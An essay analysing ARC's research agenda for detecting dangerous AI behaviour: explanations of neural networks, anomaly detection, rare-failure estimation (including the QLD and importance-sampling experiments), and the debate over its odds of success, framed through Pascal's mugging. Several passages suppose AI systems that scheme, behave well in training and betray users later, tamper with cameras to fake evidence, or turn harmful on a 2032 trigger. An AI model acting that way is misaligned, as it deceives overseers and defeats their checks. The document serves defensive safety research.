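Matolcsi gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A good explanation in the ordinary sense would derive both facts from gravity. If the search rewarded such connections, it might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that was planning a deception. Restricting the search to the model's own thinking would not solve this, because Matolcsi expects an AI system's psychology, like a person's, to be full of patterns that the system cannot explain.

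ARC hoped that a reliable but slow catastrophe detector would help, because researchers could work backwards from its outputs to the parts of the model that mattered. Matolcsi doubts that the detector and the model would have matching parts. A strong chess network often picks the same move as a program that searches every continuation, but he cannot imagine how anyone would match the network's activity to steps in the program's search.

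A commenter defending ARC argued that ordinary training already solves a version of this problem. Gradient descent finds a good balance between memorising facts and deriving them from general rules without being told which to do for each fact, and a well-designed search for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find whatever improves the model's performance. The search has to pick out scheming, which may not improve performance, from the many other details that don't improve it either.

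Christiano says ARC no longer thinks it needs to make this choice. In 2025 it imagined an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X using an explanation π. It now imagines a family G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of computation available. If X has no special structure, as in a network with random weights, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC wants one explanation of about a trillion parameters that helps with any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. π leaves out details without structure, which the estimator handles by using more computation.

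The search therefore no longer depends on guessing which parts of a network might hide deception, because π should capture all the structure that training put there. This removes Matolcsi's problem but gives ARC a harder one, because it must now explain everything the network has learned, which it cannot yet do for networks with a few hundred parameters. Christiano accepts that the changes make the agenda "look a lot more ambitious". He also says that ARC must still choose which facts to learn from real-world data, and proposes learning at least whatever the AI could have learned from that data, by training on a similar prediction task.

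### Telling harmful anomalies from harmless ones

Matolcsi tests anomaly detection on a version of Christiano's vault example in which an AI guards the diamond. A thief sends in a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down so that the diamond drops back into place. The AI has done its job, but in a way that looks nothing like training. Matolcsi doubts that any method could treat this defense as normal and still flag tampered cameras.

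His colleagues agreed there would be some false alarms but expected them only in outlandish cases. He thought a thief with an unfamiliar drill might be enough to cause one. They could not settle the disagreement because there was no detection algorithm to argue about.

A method could also miss real betrayals, because in one sense they aren't unusual. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and it eventually betrays its users for the same reason.

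ARC's most developed idea for separating the cases was that faked evidence is fragile. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the thief get the diamond, but the cameras would all show the same thing. If the AI had tampered with the cameras, removing half of its actions could leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi finds this clever but points out that a thief may tamper with cameras too. An honest AI would have to defend all of them, and removing half of its actions would leave some undefended. The pictures would then conflict, and the method would wrongly flag the honest AI. ARC had no solution to this.

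ARC still has none and has mostly set anomaly detection aside. Christiano still expects explanations to help separate the causes of good results, but he says in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has spent little time on this because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

Matolcsi also worries about the case Xu conceded, in which a hostile model acts only on a trigger too improbable for any estimate to detect.

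These objections no longer directly affect Christiano's 10%, because his definition of full success leaves out anomaly detection. But they do affect the payoff, since success will remove less of the risk if ARC can explain a network but cannot recognise faked evidence or detect the rarest triggers.

### From several obstacles to nearly zero

Matolcsi compares ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic. In his analogy, the group studying tiny networks was laying bricks in Liverpool, while the group discussing how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write was laying the road in New York. A few of his objections are that something may be impossible, but most are that ARC wanted to build something extremely ambitious and had almost nothing so far.

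Matolcsi does not give odds for each obstacle, but a plan that has to overcome all of them can easily have a low chance of success. In his account, ARC needs a formal language for explanations, a way to handle learned facts, a way to direct the search and a way to use the results. If each has a 30% chance, independent of the others, the chance of all four is 0.8%. If each has a 10% chance, it is one in 10,000. One practical condition is that the search has to begin when training does, so a developer still building on a base model from 2024 might have to train a new one from scratch.

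Multiplying like this can make a project look worse than it is. ARC's obstacles are related, so overcoming one would be evidence that its basic ideas are sound and that it can overcome the others. Suppose the hardest step has a 30% chance and each of the other three has a 70% chance once ARC has done it. The total is then about 10%, Christiano's figure. ARC might also need only one of its two uses for explanations to work. Christiano and Matolcsi could therefore agree about the hardest step and still disagree more than tenfold about the whole project.

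In his 2026 reply, Christiano says that the new plan moves difficulty to the earlier steps and makes the later ones look much more plausible. If the hardest step now has only a 15% chance but each later one has a 90% chance, the total is 11%, almost the same as before, but a failure would probably come early and be easy to recognise. In 2025, ARC could have answered a failed explanation by saying that the behaviour was just an empirical regularity. Christiano says that ARC no longer has this excuse for purely computational systems.

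ARC was too optimistic about the steps it considered easier, which gives some reason to doubt that the later steps will be easy. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three very difficult steps: formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular case of a behaviour fits its explanation. It named finding them as the main technical risk and predicted significant progress on the other two within six months. By the time Matolcsi left, ARC had deprioritised the full formal language, and checking whether a behaviour fits its explanation is the part of anomaly detection that nobody can yet define.

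### Pascal's mugging

Matolcsi admits that "~0%" may sound overconfident and says he is nervous about writing it. But if he raised the number for fear of overconfidence, he would "Pascal-mug [himself] into working at ARC given the stakes". He therefore reports his inside view, the estimate he gets from the details of the plan, without adjusting for the chance that he has misjudged them.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces the phrase "Pascal's mugging" to a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced in a blog post. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic to give him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion.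 The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal, who maximises expected value, gives up his wallet.

Almost everyone thinks Pascal has made a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify. Becoming more sceptical does not help him, because the mugger can always promise more. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a big enough one.

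*How to avoid maximizing expected utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Someone who always maximises expected utility can needlessly end up destitute by paying for long shots that never succeed. Monton's rule protects Pascal in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, and it matches how people treat most remote possibilities in ordinary life.

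The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, largely by showing how much one has to give up to avoid it. He starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99% chance of saving ten seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. If every step cuts the probability by a hundredth of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten, the chance falls below one in ten billion after about 2,300 steps. Each step seemed like an improvement, so the last gamble should be better than the certainty. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some step no increase in the number of lives could make up for a slightly lower chance, or deny that a series of improvements makes things better overall. Wilkinson adds that for someone who rejects fanaticism, the right choice may depend on how well life went in ancient civilisations that the choice cannot affect.

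Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar impasse and do not say which unattractive option to choose. Cibinel (2023) argues that a cut-off like Monton's does not resolve it, because any precise version of the rule either allows fanatical choices again or leads to circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But fanaticism also has a serious drawback. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, points out that nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so a consistent fanatic would have to spend their life pursuing the slightest chance of it.

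Fortunately, nobody has to resolve this dispute to decide whether to work at ARC.

### Whether ARC's odds are that small

The probabilities in the ARC debate are far larger than those in these thought experiments. The table uses the illustrative inputs that reproduce Christiano's estimate: a 20% risk of takeover, a counterfactual share of 0.4, and a halving of the risk if the work succeeds. It also assumes that ten researchers contribute equally.

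| Chance of full success | Chance that ARC's work prevents a takeover | One researcher's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |

Monton would ignore probabilities below about one in 2 quadrillion, and every figure in the table is far above that. Older proposals set higher thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, suggested ignoring chances of around 1 in 100,000, and Émile Borel, in the 20th century, suggested 1 in a million. If the chance of success is 10% or 1%, the chance for ARC as a whole is above even Condorcet's threshold. At 0.01%, the answer depends on which threshold one uses and whether one counts the organisation or a single researcher. It would be odd if ten people could each dismiss their own contribution as too small to matter when they could not dismiss the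 total.

People act on chances this small all the time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill note that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. At 0.01%, a researcher's share is about 1 in 2.5 million, which is the risk of death on a 200-mile drive. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, while a job at ARC takes years, but the benefit is correspondingly larger. If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, a 1-in-2.5-million chance of preventing one saves 3,200 lives in expectation.

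That number explains the pull Matolcsi worried about. Hardly any ordinary job saves 3,200 lives, so someone choosing between ARC and an ordinary job could feel obliged to choose ARC at odds of 0.01%, or much less. If they also counted all the people who might live in the future, no odds would seem low enough to refuse. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a modern mugger uses this kind of reasoning to get a free pint, arguing that buying it has some infinitesimal chance of affecting the future of humanity.

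After leaving ARC, Matolcsi went to work for the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. If that job, unlike an ordinary one, also reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, the same lives are at stake in both jobs, so the number of lives doesn't affect which is better. At a 1% chance of full success for ARC, one researcher's share of the risk reduction in the table is 0.004 percentage points, so a regulatory job that removed 0.005 points would be better. Matolcsi was therefore wrong that any number above zero would have forced him to stay. He could have put ARC's chances at 1% and still left for a job that reduced the risk more.

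Unlike the payoff the mugger promises, the payoff from ARC's work is also limited, because the work can at most eliminate the takeover risk. Once that limit is reached, promising a larger payoff can't make up for lower odds. If the chance of success falls by a factor of a thousand, so does the value of ARC's work compared with other ways to reduce the same risk.

Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that ARC's research will produce some useful practical technique. But he considers pursuing an unlikely plan in the hope of such a by-product a "somewhat useful, but suboptimal" way to work on AI safety. Jacob Hilton, who replied to him in 2025, puts more weight on what partial success could achieve. A researcher who has stopped believing in the plan may also do worse work on it than a more hopeful replacement, so less would be lost if they left.

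### Letting the stakes change the number

Like Matolcsi, the philosopher David Thorstad refuses to assign a modest probability just to be safe. He criticises defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, for giving its most ambitious assumptions a "nontrivial" probability without much argument. One such assumption is that the risk of human extinction is high today but will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay low for perhaps a million years. Its defenders often say that even a 1% chance of this would make the future overwhelmingly important. Thorstad answers that 1% is not a natural minimum. He would give a probability below 10^-100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities because at most one of the many competing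 versions can be true.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, says his 1% was only an illustration. His point was that when the stakes are high, showing that a hypothesis is unlikely is not enough to dismiss it. He also objects that people start from different views of what is plausible, so neither side can demand that the other do all the arguing.

ARC's 10% estimate is better supported than the claims Thorstad attacks. Christiano has given reasons for it, including the long record of mathematicians eventually explaining surprising patterns. But his reasons don't show why the number should be 10% rather than 1%. Matolcsi's detailed reasons for pessimism have the same problem, because the fact that nobody knows how to build something supports a 1% chance about as well as it supports a 0.01% chance.

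The stakes sometimes do affect how likely a claim is. The mugger can promise 1,000 quadrillion happy days as easily as ten, so a larger promise deserves less belief. The economist Robin Hanson proposed lowering the probability of such claims in proportion to the number of lives one person would supposedly control, because few people can ever be in that position. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls this a leverage penalty and notes Yudkowsky's objection that it could lead people to dismiss claims they have good evidence for. High stakes can also attract researchers who want to believe their work will save the world, which is a reason to discount their estimates.

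None of this justifies Matolcsi's refusal to raise his number. The chance that an automatic search can find explanations of neural networks does not depend on how many people a takeover would kill, or on where he would have to work if the search could find them. He should estimate how likely he is to be wrong and include that in his number. Suppose he gives ARC a 0.01% chance based on his analysis of the plan, but there is a 2% chance that he has misunderstood something important and the right figure is 10%. His overall estimate should then be about 0.2%. If there is a 20% chance that he has misunderstood, it should be about 2%. He says he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so 20% does not seem too high.

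If Matolcsi kept his estimate separate from his decision, he could report 0.2% or 2% and still decline to spend his career on the work. The separation matters to other people, who may have different alternatives. Someone deciding whether to join ARC would need to know whether "~0%" means one in 500 or one in a billion.

Matolcsi says what would change his mind, which suggests his probability is not extremely small. In 2025 ARC was trying to explain small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. He wrote that if ARC found a single method that worked for several networks doing different tasks of this kind, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have hope that the method could extend to realistic models. If such a result is 100 times as likely when ARC's plan can work as when it can't, someone who started at 0.1% would rise to about 9%, which is reasonable grounds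 for hope, while someone who started at 0.001% would reach only 0.1%.

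## Jacob Hilton's case for partial success and useful by-products

In his 2025 reply to Matolcsi's first post, Jacob Hilton took several of the objections seriously, especially false alarms in anomaly detection, the risk that an estimator's noise would hide tiny probabilities, and the problem of facts that a model has simply learned. But he thought the research was worth doing even if the full plan never worked.

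### A theory that works on neural networks

Hilton said he was giving a personal opinion that others at ARC might not share. He thinks the best reason to continue is that ARC could produce a formal theory of explanations that applies convincingly to neural networks. He expects such a theory to be useful for something, and probably for quite a lot, just as a complete account of a network's inner workings would be. On this view, low probability estimation and anomaly detection are mainly test cases, which ARC could revise or replace. Hilton also hopes the work will produce something useful along the way, but this is a smaller part of his case.

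This goal is easier than full success because ARC could reach it without knowing how to recognise faked evidence or detect the rarest triggers. In 2022, ARC made a similar argument for an earlier version of the plan. It expected that defining explanations formally, and checking whether a particular case fits one, would be very valuable even if explanations proved extremely hard to find.

The weakness of Hilton's argument is that he says "useful for something" without naming a use. Matolcsi agreed that the theory would be exciting in itself, but he didn't think ARC could develop it without solving the problem of learned facts. He suspected the problem would arise even for a method that explained a varied set of small networks doing simple calculations. ARC could avoid it by explaining such networks one at a time, but he was "not that excited about that". He asked Hilton for a goal that avoided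 learned facts and would still have many applications.

Hilton discussed this with others and conceded that Matolcsi was basically right. Any model realistic enough to be worrying will have learned from real-world data. They could think of only one exception, which was estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. For example, one neural network could turn random numbers into inputs and another could judge the outputs, which would make the whole question mathematical.

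Hilton did not find this exception compelling. ARC would have to explain the parts of the model that matter to the formal question without explaining everything else the model had learned, and those other learned facts might still make this harder. The answer would also be less useful because it would apply only to the formal inputs. Matolcsi had made the related point to another reader that a network that generates realistic inputs must itself have learned from real data, so somebody would still have to explain what it had learned.

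Hilton conceded only part of the point. He still thought that learned facts were no harder than the rest of the theory, and that they would be much easier to study once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he agreed that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent. By 2026, ARC had largely gone back to the order he originally preferred, with explanations first. This order gives the intermediate goal a clear first test, but it delays work on learned facts, which every realistic use depends on.

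### The rare-word experiment

When Hilton and Matolcsi had this exchange, ARC's main finished by-product was Wu and Hilton's study of rare next tokens. They released it in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) uses the word "tree" as an example stand-in for the catastrophe.

The three models were trained on web text and code. Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of input, each between 21 and 34 tokens long. These included strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, jumbled English or Spanish words, and the words "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters. They drew each token independently, so most inputs were gibberish. They developed and finalised their methods on four kinds before trying the other four, and the results were similar.

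For nearly every combination of model and input, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model. Plain sampling with that budget would usually produce no examples of even the most common targets.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target and then corrects for having searched. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the search, then

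P(target) = average over inputs drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the model outputs the target, and 0 otherwise].

An input that the search draws a thousand times as often as normal therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The simpler method adjusts each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that push the model towards the target. The other method takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

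The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to it, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Neither method searches for an input that produces the target. One is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

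The more sophisticated one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each record of the model's final internal activity into two uncorrelated parts. One part lies along a direction that matters for the target, and the other contains everything else. QLD then combines every first part with every second part, just as the colors and shapes of a red triangle and a blue circle can be recombined into a blue triangle and a red circle. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and a sorting trick counts the successes without checking each combination. If the two parts contribute equally to the target, QLD can detect a one-in-a-billion event with about 32,000 samples. But it is accurate only if the parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

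The researchers scored each estimate q against the true probability p with a version of the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity, so the researchers first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that raised the zeros. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. The best constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would almost never produce the rare output.

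| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve (activation extrapolation) | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD (activation extrapolation) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Position by position (importance sampling) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk (importance sampling) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling beat QLD on average at every size. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input, Spanish words on the one-layer model. It also did worse on larger models, removing 32% of the constant guess's loss on the one-layer model but only 18% on the four-layer model, while the random walk improved from 38% to 44%. This trend is unfavourable to ARC, though three tiny models are weak evidence for it.

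### Why Matolcsi calls it a negative result

In the third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi calls the study "a cool paper" but describes the result as negative for ARC's methods. QLD was based on ARC's idea of presuming that quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. It performed worse than importance sampling, which is closely related to the red-teaming that AI developers already do. Matolcsi told a reader that these were only the first experiments and the evidence wasn't conclusive, but that nobody should count the paper as support for ARC's ideas.

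The most damaging finding, reported in an appendix, is that when Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, its performance improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. More samples would have fixed the problem if it were only noise, so they concluded that the assumption of independence was at fault. According to ARC's summary of the study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced search methods might also have done better than the two that QLD was compared with, but the researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

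But QLD was a weak test of what ARC hopes to do. It relies on samples, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate, and it looks only at the network's last layer. When an audience member at his talk asked what made QLD a "white-box" method, Hilton agreed that the distinction was somewhat arbitrary and said that the methods ARC wants would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The failure of one crude assumption about the last layer is little evidence about whether a full explanation of the network would work.

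ARC also had a reason to prefer the losing approach. Importance sampling can only measure failures it can find, and training a model to lower its estimate is much the same as red-teaming the model and training on the results. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To catch it by searching, a tester would have to forge documents from 2032 good enough to fool it. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in details such as the president's name at random and hope that at least some of the documents would be convincing. The estimator might then detect that the model would turn harmful if several internal checks all came out positive, even if nobody could write a document that passed them all.

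QLD is nowhere near being able to do this. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could block it, and that the behaviour people fear involves long outputs and actions in the world. Matolcsi illustrates the gap with the task of estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, will write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely ways for a story to end like that.

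### What later work changed

In October 2025, Hilton still described black-box methods, such as importance sampling, as "kind of in the lead". By then, ARC had gone back to simpler networks with random weights. Parulekar and Liu at Johns Hopkins University followed up on the language-model experiment in 2026, re-testing QLD and both forms of importance sampling on the same models and inputs.

Parulekar and Liu object to the fitted curve that Wu and Hilton used to raise estimates of zero. Fitting it requires the true probabilities of other rare tokens, which a developer wouldn't have. Without the curve, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed an error measure that stays finite when an estimate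 is zero and can penalise underestimates and overestimates differently.

They also built a new estimator that works on the model's internal activity. It starts with many simulated internal states, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies and slightly alters the rest, and repeats with a higher threshold. If each round keeps half the states and it takes 30 rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion.

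When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this estimator beat all three older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD beat the new estimator because QLD errs on the high side. Someone checking for catastrophes might well prefer that kind of error, so QLD looks better now than it did in 2024.

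The re-test weakens Matolcsi's negative result, since importance sampling's lead depended partly on a correction that nobody could make in practice. But it does little to support ARC's larger idea. The new estimator is still a form of sampling, and its simulated states come from a distribution that also treats different parts of the activity as independent. Parulekar and Liu trace some of the estimator's worst underestimates to that distribution. Their results suggest that looking inside a network can help, but they don't show that anyone can deduce its failure rate.

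Other researchers have moved beyond single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct the estimate for the change. Parulekar and Liu say this takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. They also cite work from 2025 that forecasts the growth in rare failures as models are used more widely. ARC's study gave other researchers a problem and a benchmark, but several groups now work on rare failures without ARC's theory, so ARC probably can't claim much credit for any practical tools that result.

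### How much partial products add

Suppose ARC has a 50% chance of producing a useful by-product worth 2% of the full payoff. In the illustrative case used for Christiano's estimate, full success removes half of a 20% takeover risk, or 10 percentage points, and the counterfactual share is 0.4. The by-product would then be worth 0.2 points if it appeared. If the same counterfactual share applies, its expected value is

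0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 percentage points.

| Chance of full success | Value from full success | Value from by-products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At Christiano's 10%, by-products increase the total by a tenth and would rarely change a decision. At 1%, they double it. At Matolcsi's near-zero estimate, they are the only reason to do the work. By-products therefore matter most to people who have little confidence in the plan, and these people also have the most reason to ask whether 50% and 2% are realistic.

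The 2% looks generous for anything ARC had produced by 2025. In this example, it means the by-product alone would prevent a takeover in one out of every 500 futures. A benchmark for rare tokens in tiny models is a respectable research contribution, but it's hard to see how it would do that.

Matolcsi suggests an approach that might be more useful, in which a red-teamer looks for a whole range of inputs on which the estimated chance of misbehaviour is high, rather than a specific input that makes the model misbehave. The developer could then train the model to lower that estimate. The estimates wouldn't have to be accurate, as long as training to lower them made the model safer. Matolcsi thinks research on this with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be "fairly useful". He is more hopeful about getting practical techniques from anomaly detection, which ARC has since mostly set aside.

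Hilton's intermediate goal could be worth much more than a by-product, but its chances are tied to those of the full plan. Suppose that a working theory of explanations would be worth 20% of the full payoff by itself, and that producing it is the hardest step in the plan. With a 30% chance at that step and a 70% chance at each of the three later ones, ARC has a 20% chance of producing only the theory. That outcome adds about 0.16 points, compared with 0.4 from full success.

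ARC's newer plan, which moves difficulty to the early steps, makes this fallback less valuable. With a 15% chance at the hardest step and a 90% chance at each later one, the chance of getting only the theory falls to 4%, which is worth about 0.03 points. The more confident ARC is that the theory would lead to full success, the less the theory adds as a fallback. It adds most for someone who thinks ARC could explain neural networks but would struggle to use the explanations. Matolcsi doubts that ARC could do either, so Hilton's argument gives him little reason to change his mind.

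### Comparison with ordinary interpretability

The table above compares ARC's work with doing nothing. But researchers who left ARC would do something else, and the most similar option is ordinary interpretability research, where researchers usually settle for a partial understanding of a network. If the former ARC researchers had a 75% chance of producing an equally valuable result there, their work would be worth 0.06 points. ARC's work would be worth 0.38 points more than that at a 10% chance of full success and 0.02 points more at 1%, but 0.02 points less at 0%. The break-even point is a 0.5% chance of full success. If ordinary interpretability were worth 0.12 points, the break-even point would rise to 2%.

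By-products alone therefore can't justify ARC's work unless ARC produces them at least as well as the alternative does. That seems unlikely, since people who aim to make useful techniques will probably make more of them than people who hope to find some while pursuing another goal. Matolcsi's own example of a valuable by-product is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's activity into simpler features, and it came from interpretability research.

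Matolcsi nevertheless thinks critics should judge ARC by the same standards as everyone else in the field. He says most of its daily work in early 2025 was similar to ordinary interpretability research, and most interpretability researchers have no specific plan for solving alignment. He thinks ARC shouldn't get less credit for an ambitious plan that fails than others get for having no such plan. This is a fair way to judge past work, but someone deciding what to do next still has to ask which job would produce more.

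*AlgZoo* gives some direct evidence of what ARC's researchers can do with conventional methods. It describes their attempts to understand small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, they worked out from the weights that it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, they found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one is left out. They used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original, but they could not turn the idea into a competitive estimate of the original's accuracy.

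None of this would make an AI system safer any time soon. But it is a poor guide to what the same people would achieve in more practical work, because they chose these networks as a warm-up for ARC's own agenda. Other researchers may not have done better by ARC's standard. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he doesn't think any existing interpretability method can handle the networks in the collection. One commenter claims to have calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but has kept the code private.

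ARC's researchers might also add less to ordinary interpretability than the people already working on it do. Many of them are theorists, and the field is much larger than ARC, so somebody else would be more likely to make the same discoveries without them. ARC's work and ordinary interpretability could also fail for the same reason. ARC argued in 2022 that if finding explanations is intractable, interpretability in general faces an important obstacle. But this argument applies mainly to attempts to understand a network completely. A partial description could still help a developer notice that a model is lying.

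For some people, the best alternative is outside interpretability, such as a job in regulation or one improving existing safety methods. If that job would reduce the risk by 0.2 points, ARC would need a 4% chance of full success to match it, even with the by-products included.

A clear failure would be useful too, because ARC's researchers could move to other work and anyone planning something similar could learn from it. If a team finds out after one year that a three-year project can't work, it loses only a third of the planned time. This requires a test that the project can fail. Hilton told Matolcsi that ARC's top priority should be to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them.

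## ARC's move to a testable target and its results on random networks

In 2025 ARC adopted the kind of test Hilton had asked for. It set out to show that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. Eric Neyman, writing for ARC that November, explained that ARC had previously wanted to produce mechanistic estimates but had no benchmark for when one was good enough. Sampling provides that benchmark, because anyone can run both methods on the same network and compare the errors.

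### The matching sampling principle in full

Let M be a network design and θ the parameters of one particular network. The network takes an input c, which fixes the question someone is asking about the network, and an input x, which varies at random. The estimator's task is to find the network's average output over x for a given c.

The matching sampling principle holds that for every design M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, such that G meets these conditions at every error tolerance ε:

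- Explanation length: |π| ≤ O(|θ|). The explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the list of parameters.
- Run time: O(Time(M_θ)/ε²). The estimator takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Squared error: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]. Averaged over random questions, the error is no larger than sampling's would be.
- Method: G is mechanistic.

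For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network. Its average squared error must then be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 10,000 random samples would achieve.

Someone has to design the estimator before seeing the parameters, so it cannot be tailored to one network. The explanation likewise has to come before the question.

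The principle is broad. Neyman shows that it would be enough to find one estimator that works for every computer program cut off after a million steps, because such a program can imitate any network. No experiment could refute the principle, since failing to find an estimator does not show that none exists. Tests can show ARC failing only on particular cases, such as one kind of network with one way of choosing its weights. The new target made progress measurable by replacing a general hope with a list of such cases.

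An estimator can match sampling and still miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion, and the estimator is given as much time as a million runs would take. An estimate of zero would have a squared error of 10^-18, well below the roughly 10^-15 that the principle allows, but it would be useless to someone worried about the failure. ARC therefore needs estimators that do much better than the principle requires, and it has to check separately how they perform on rare events.

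The first case ARC solved was a geometry problem about what fraction of all directions lie within 90 degrees of every direction in a randomly chosen set. ARC's algorithm takes the chosen directions one at a time and updates a polynomial that approximates the answer. Neyman reported that the same approach also worked for some random logic formulas and random matrices. None of these cases needed an explanation, because random objects have no learned structure.

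### How cumulant propagation works

ARC then moved to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to every result. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers.

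ARC's algorithm for these networks, cumulant propagation, starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network on an input. The description uses statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' average values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from a Gaussian.

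The calculation that Wu and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Start with the inputs. They are independent and Gaussian, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and every other cumulant is zero.
2. Pass the cumulants through the weight matrix. Given the incoming cumulants, this step is exact. If two neurons average 0.5 and 0.2, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 3 and −1, it averages 1.3 before ReLU. Similar rules apply to the higher orders.
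3. Pass the cumulants through ReLU. This is harder because ReLU has a kink at zero. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a series of polynomials chosen to fit a Gaussian with that neuron's average and variance. It then combines the terms of the series with the incoming cumulants, leaving out the smaller contributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, apply the last weight matrix, and read off the averages at the output.

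In a wide network with the random weights that Wu and colleagues use, a first-layer neuron has an average of 0 and a variance of about 2 before ReLU. After ReLU, its average is 1/√π, or about 0.564. In a network with only one hidden layer, these averages are enough to calculate the average of each output, which is their weighted sum, because the values entering ReLU are exactly Gaussian. In deeper networks, the second ReLU receives weighted sums of the first layer's non-negative outputs. Those sums are only roughly Gaussian, so the third-order cumulants start to matter.

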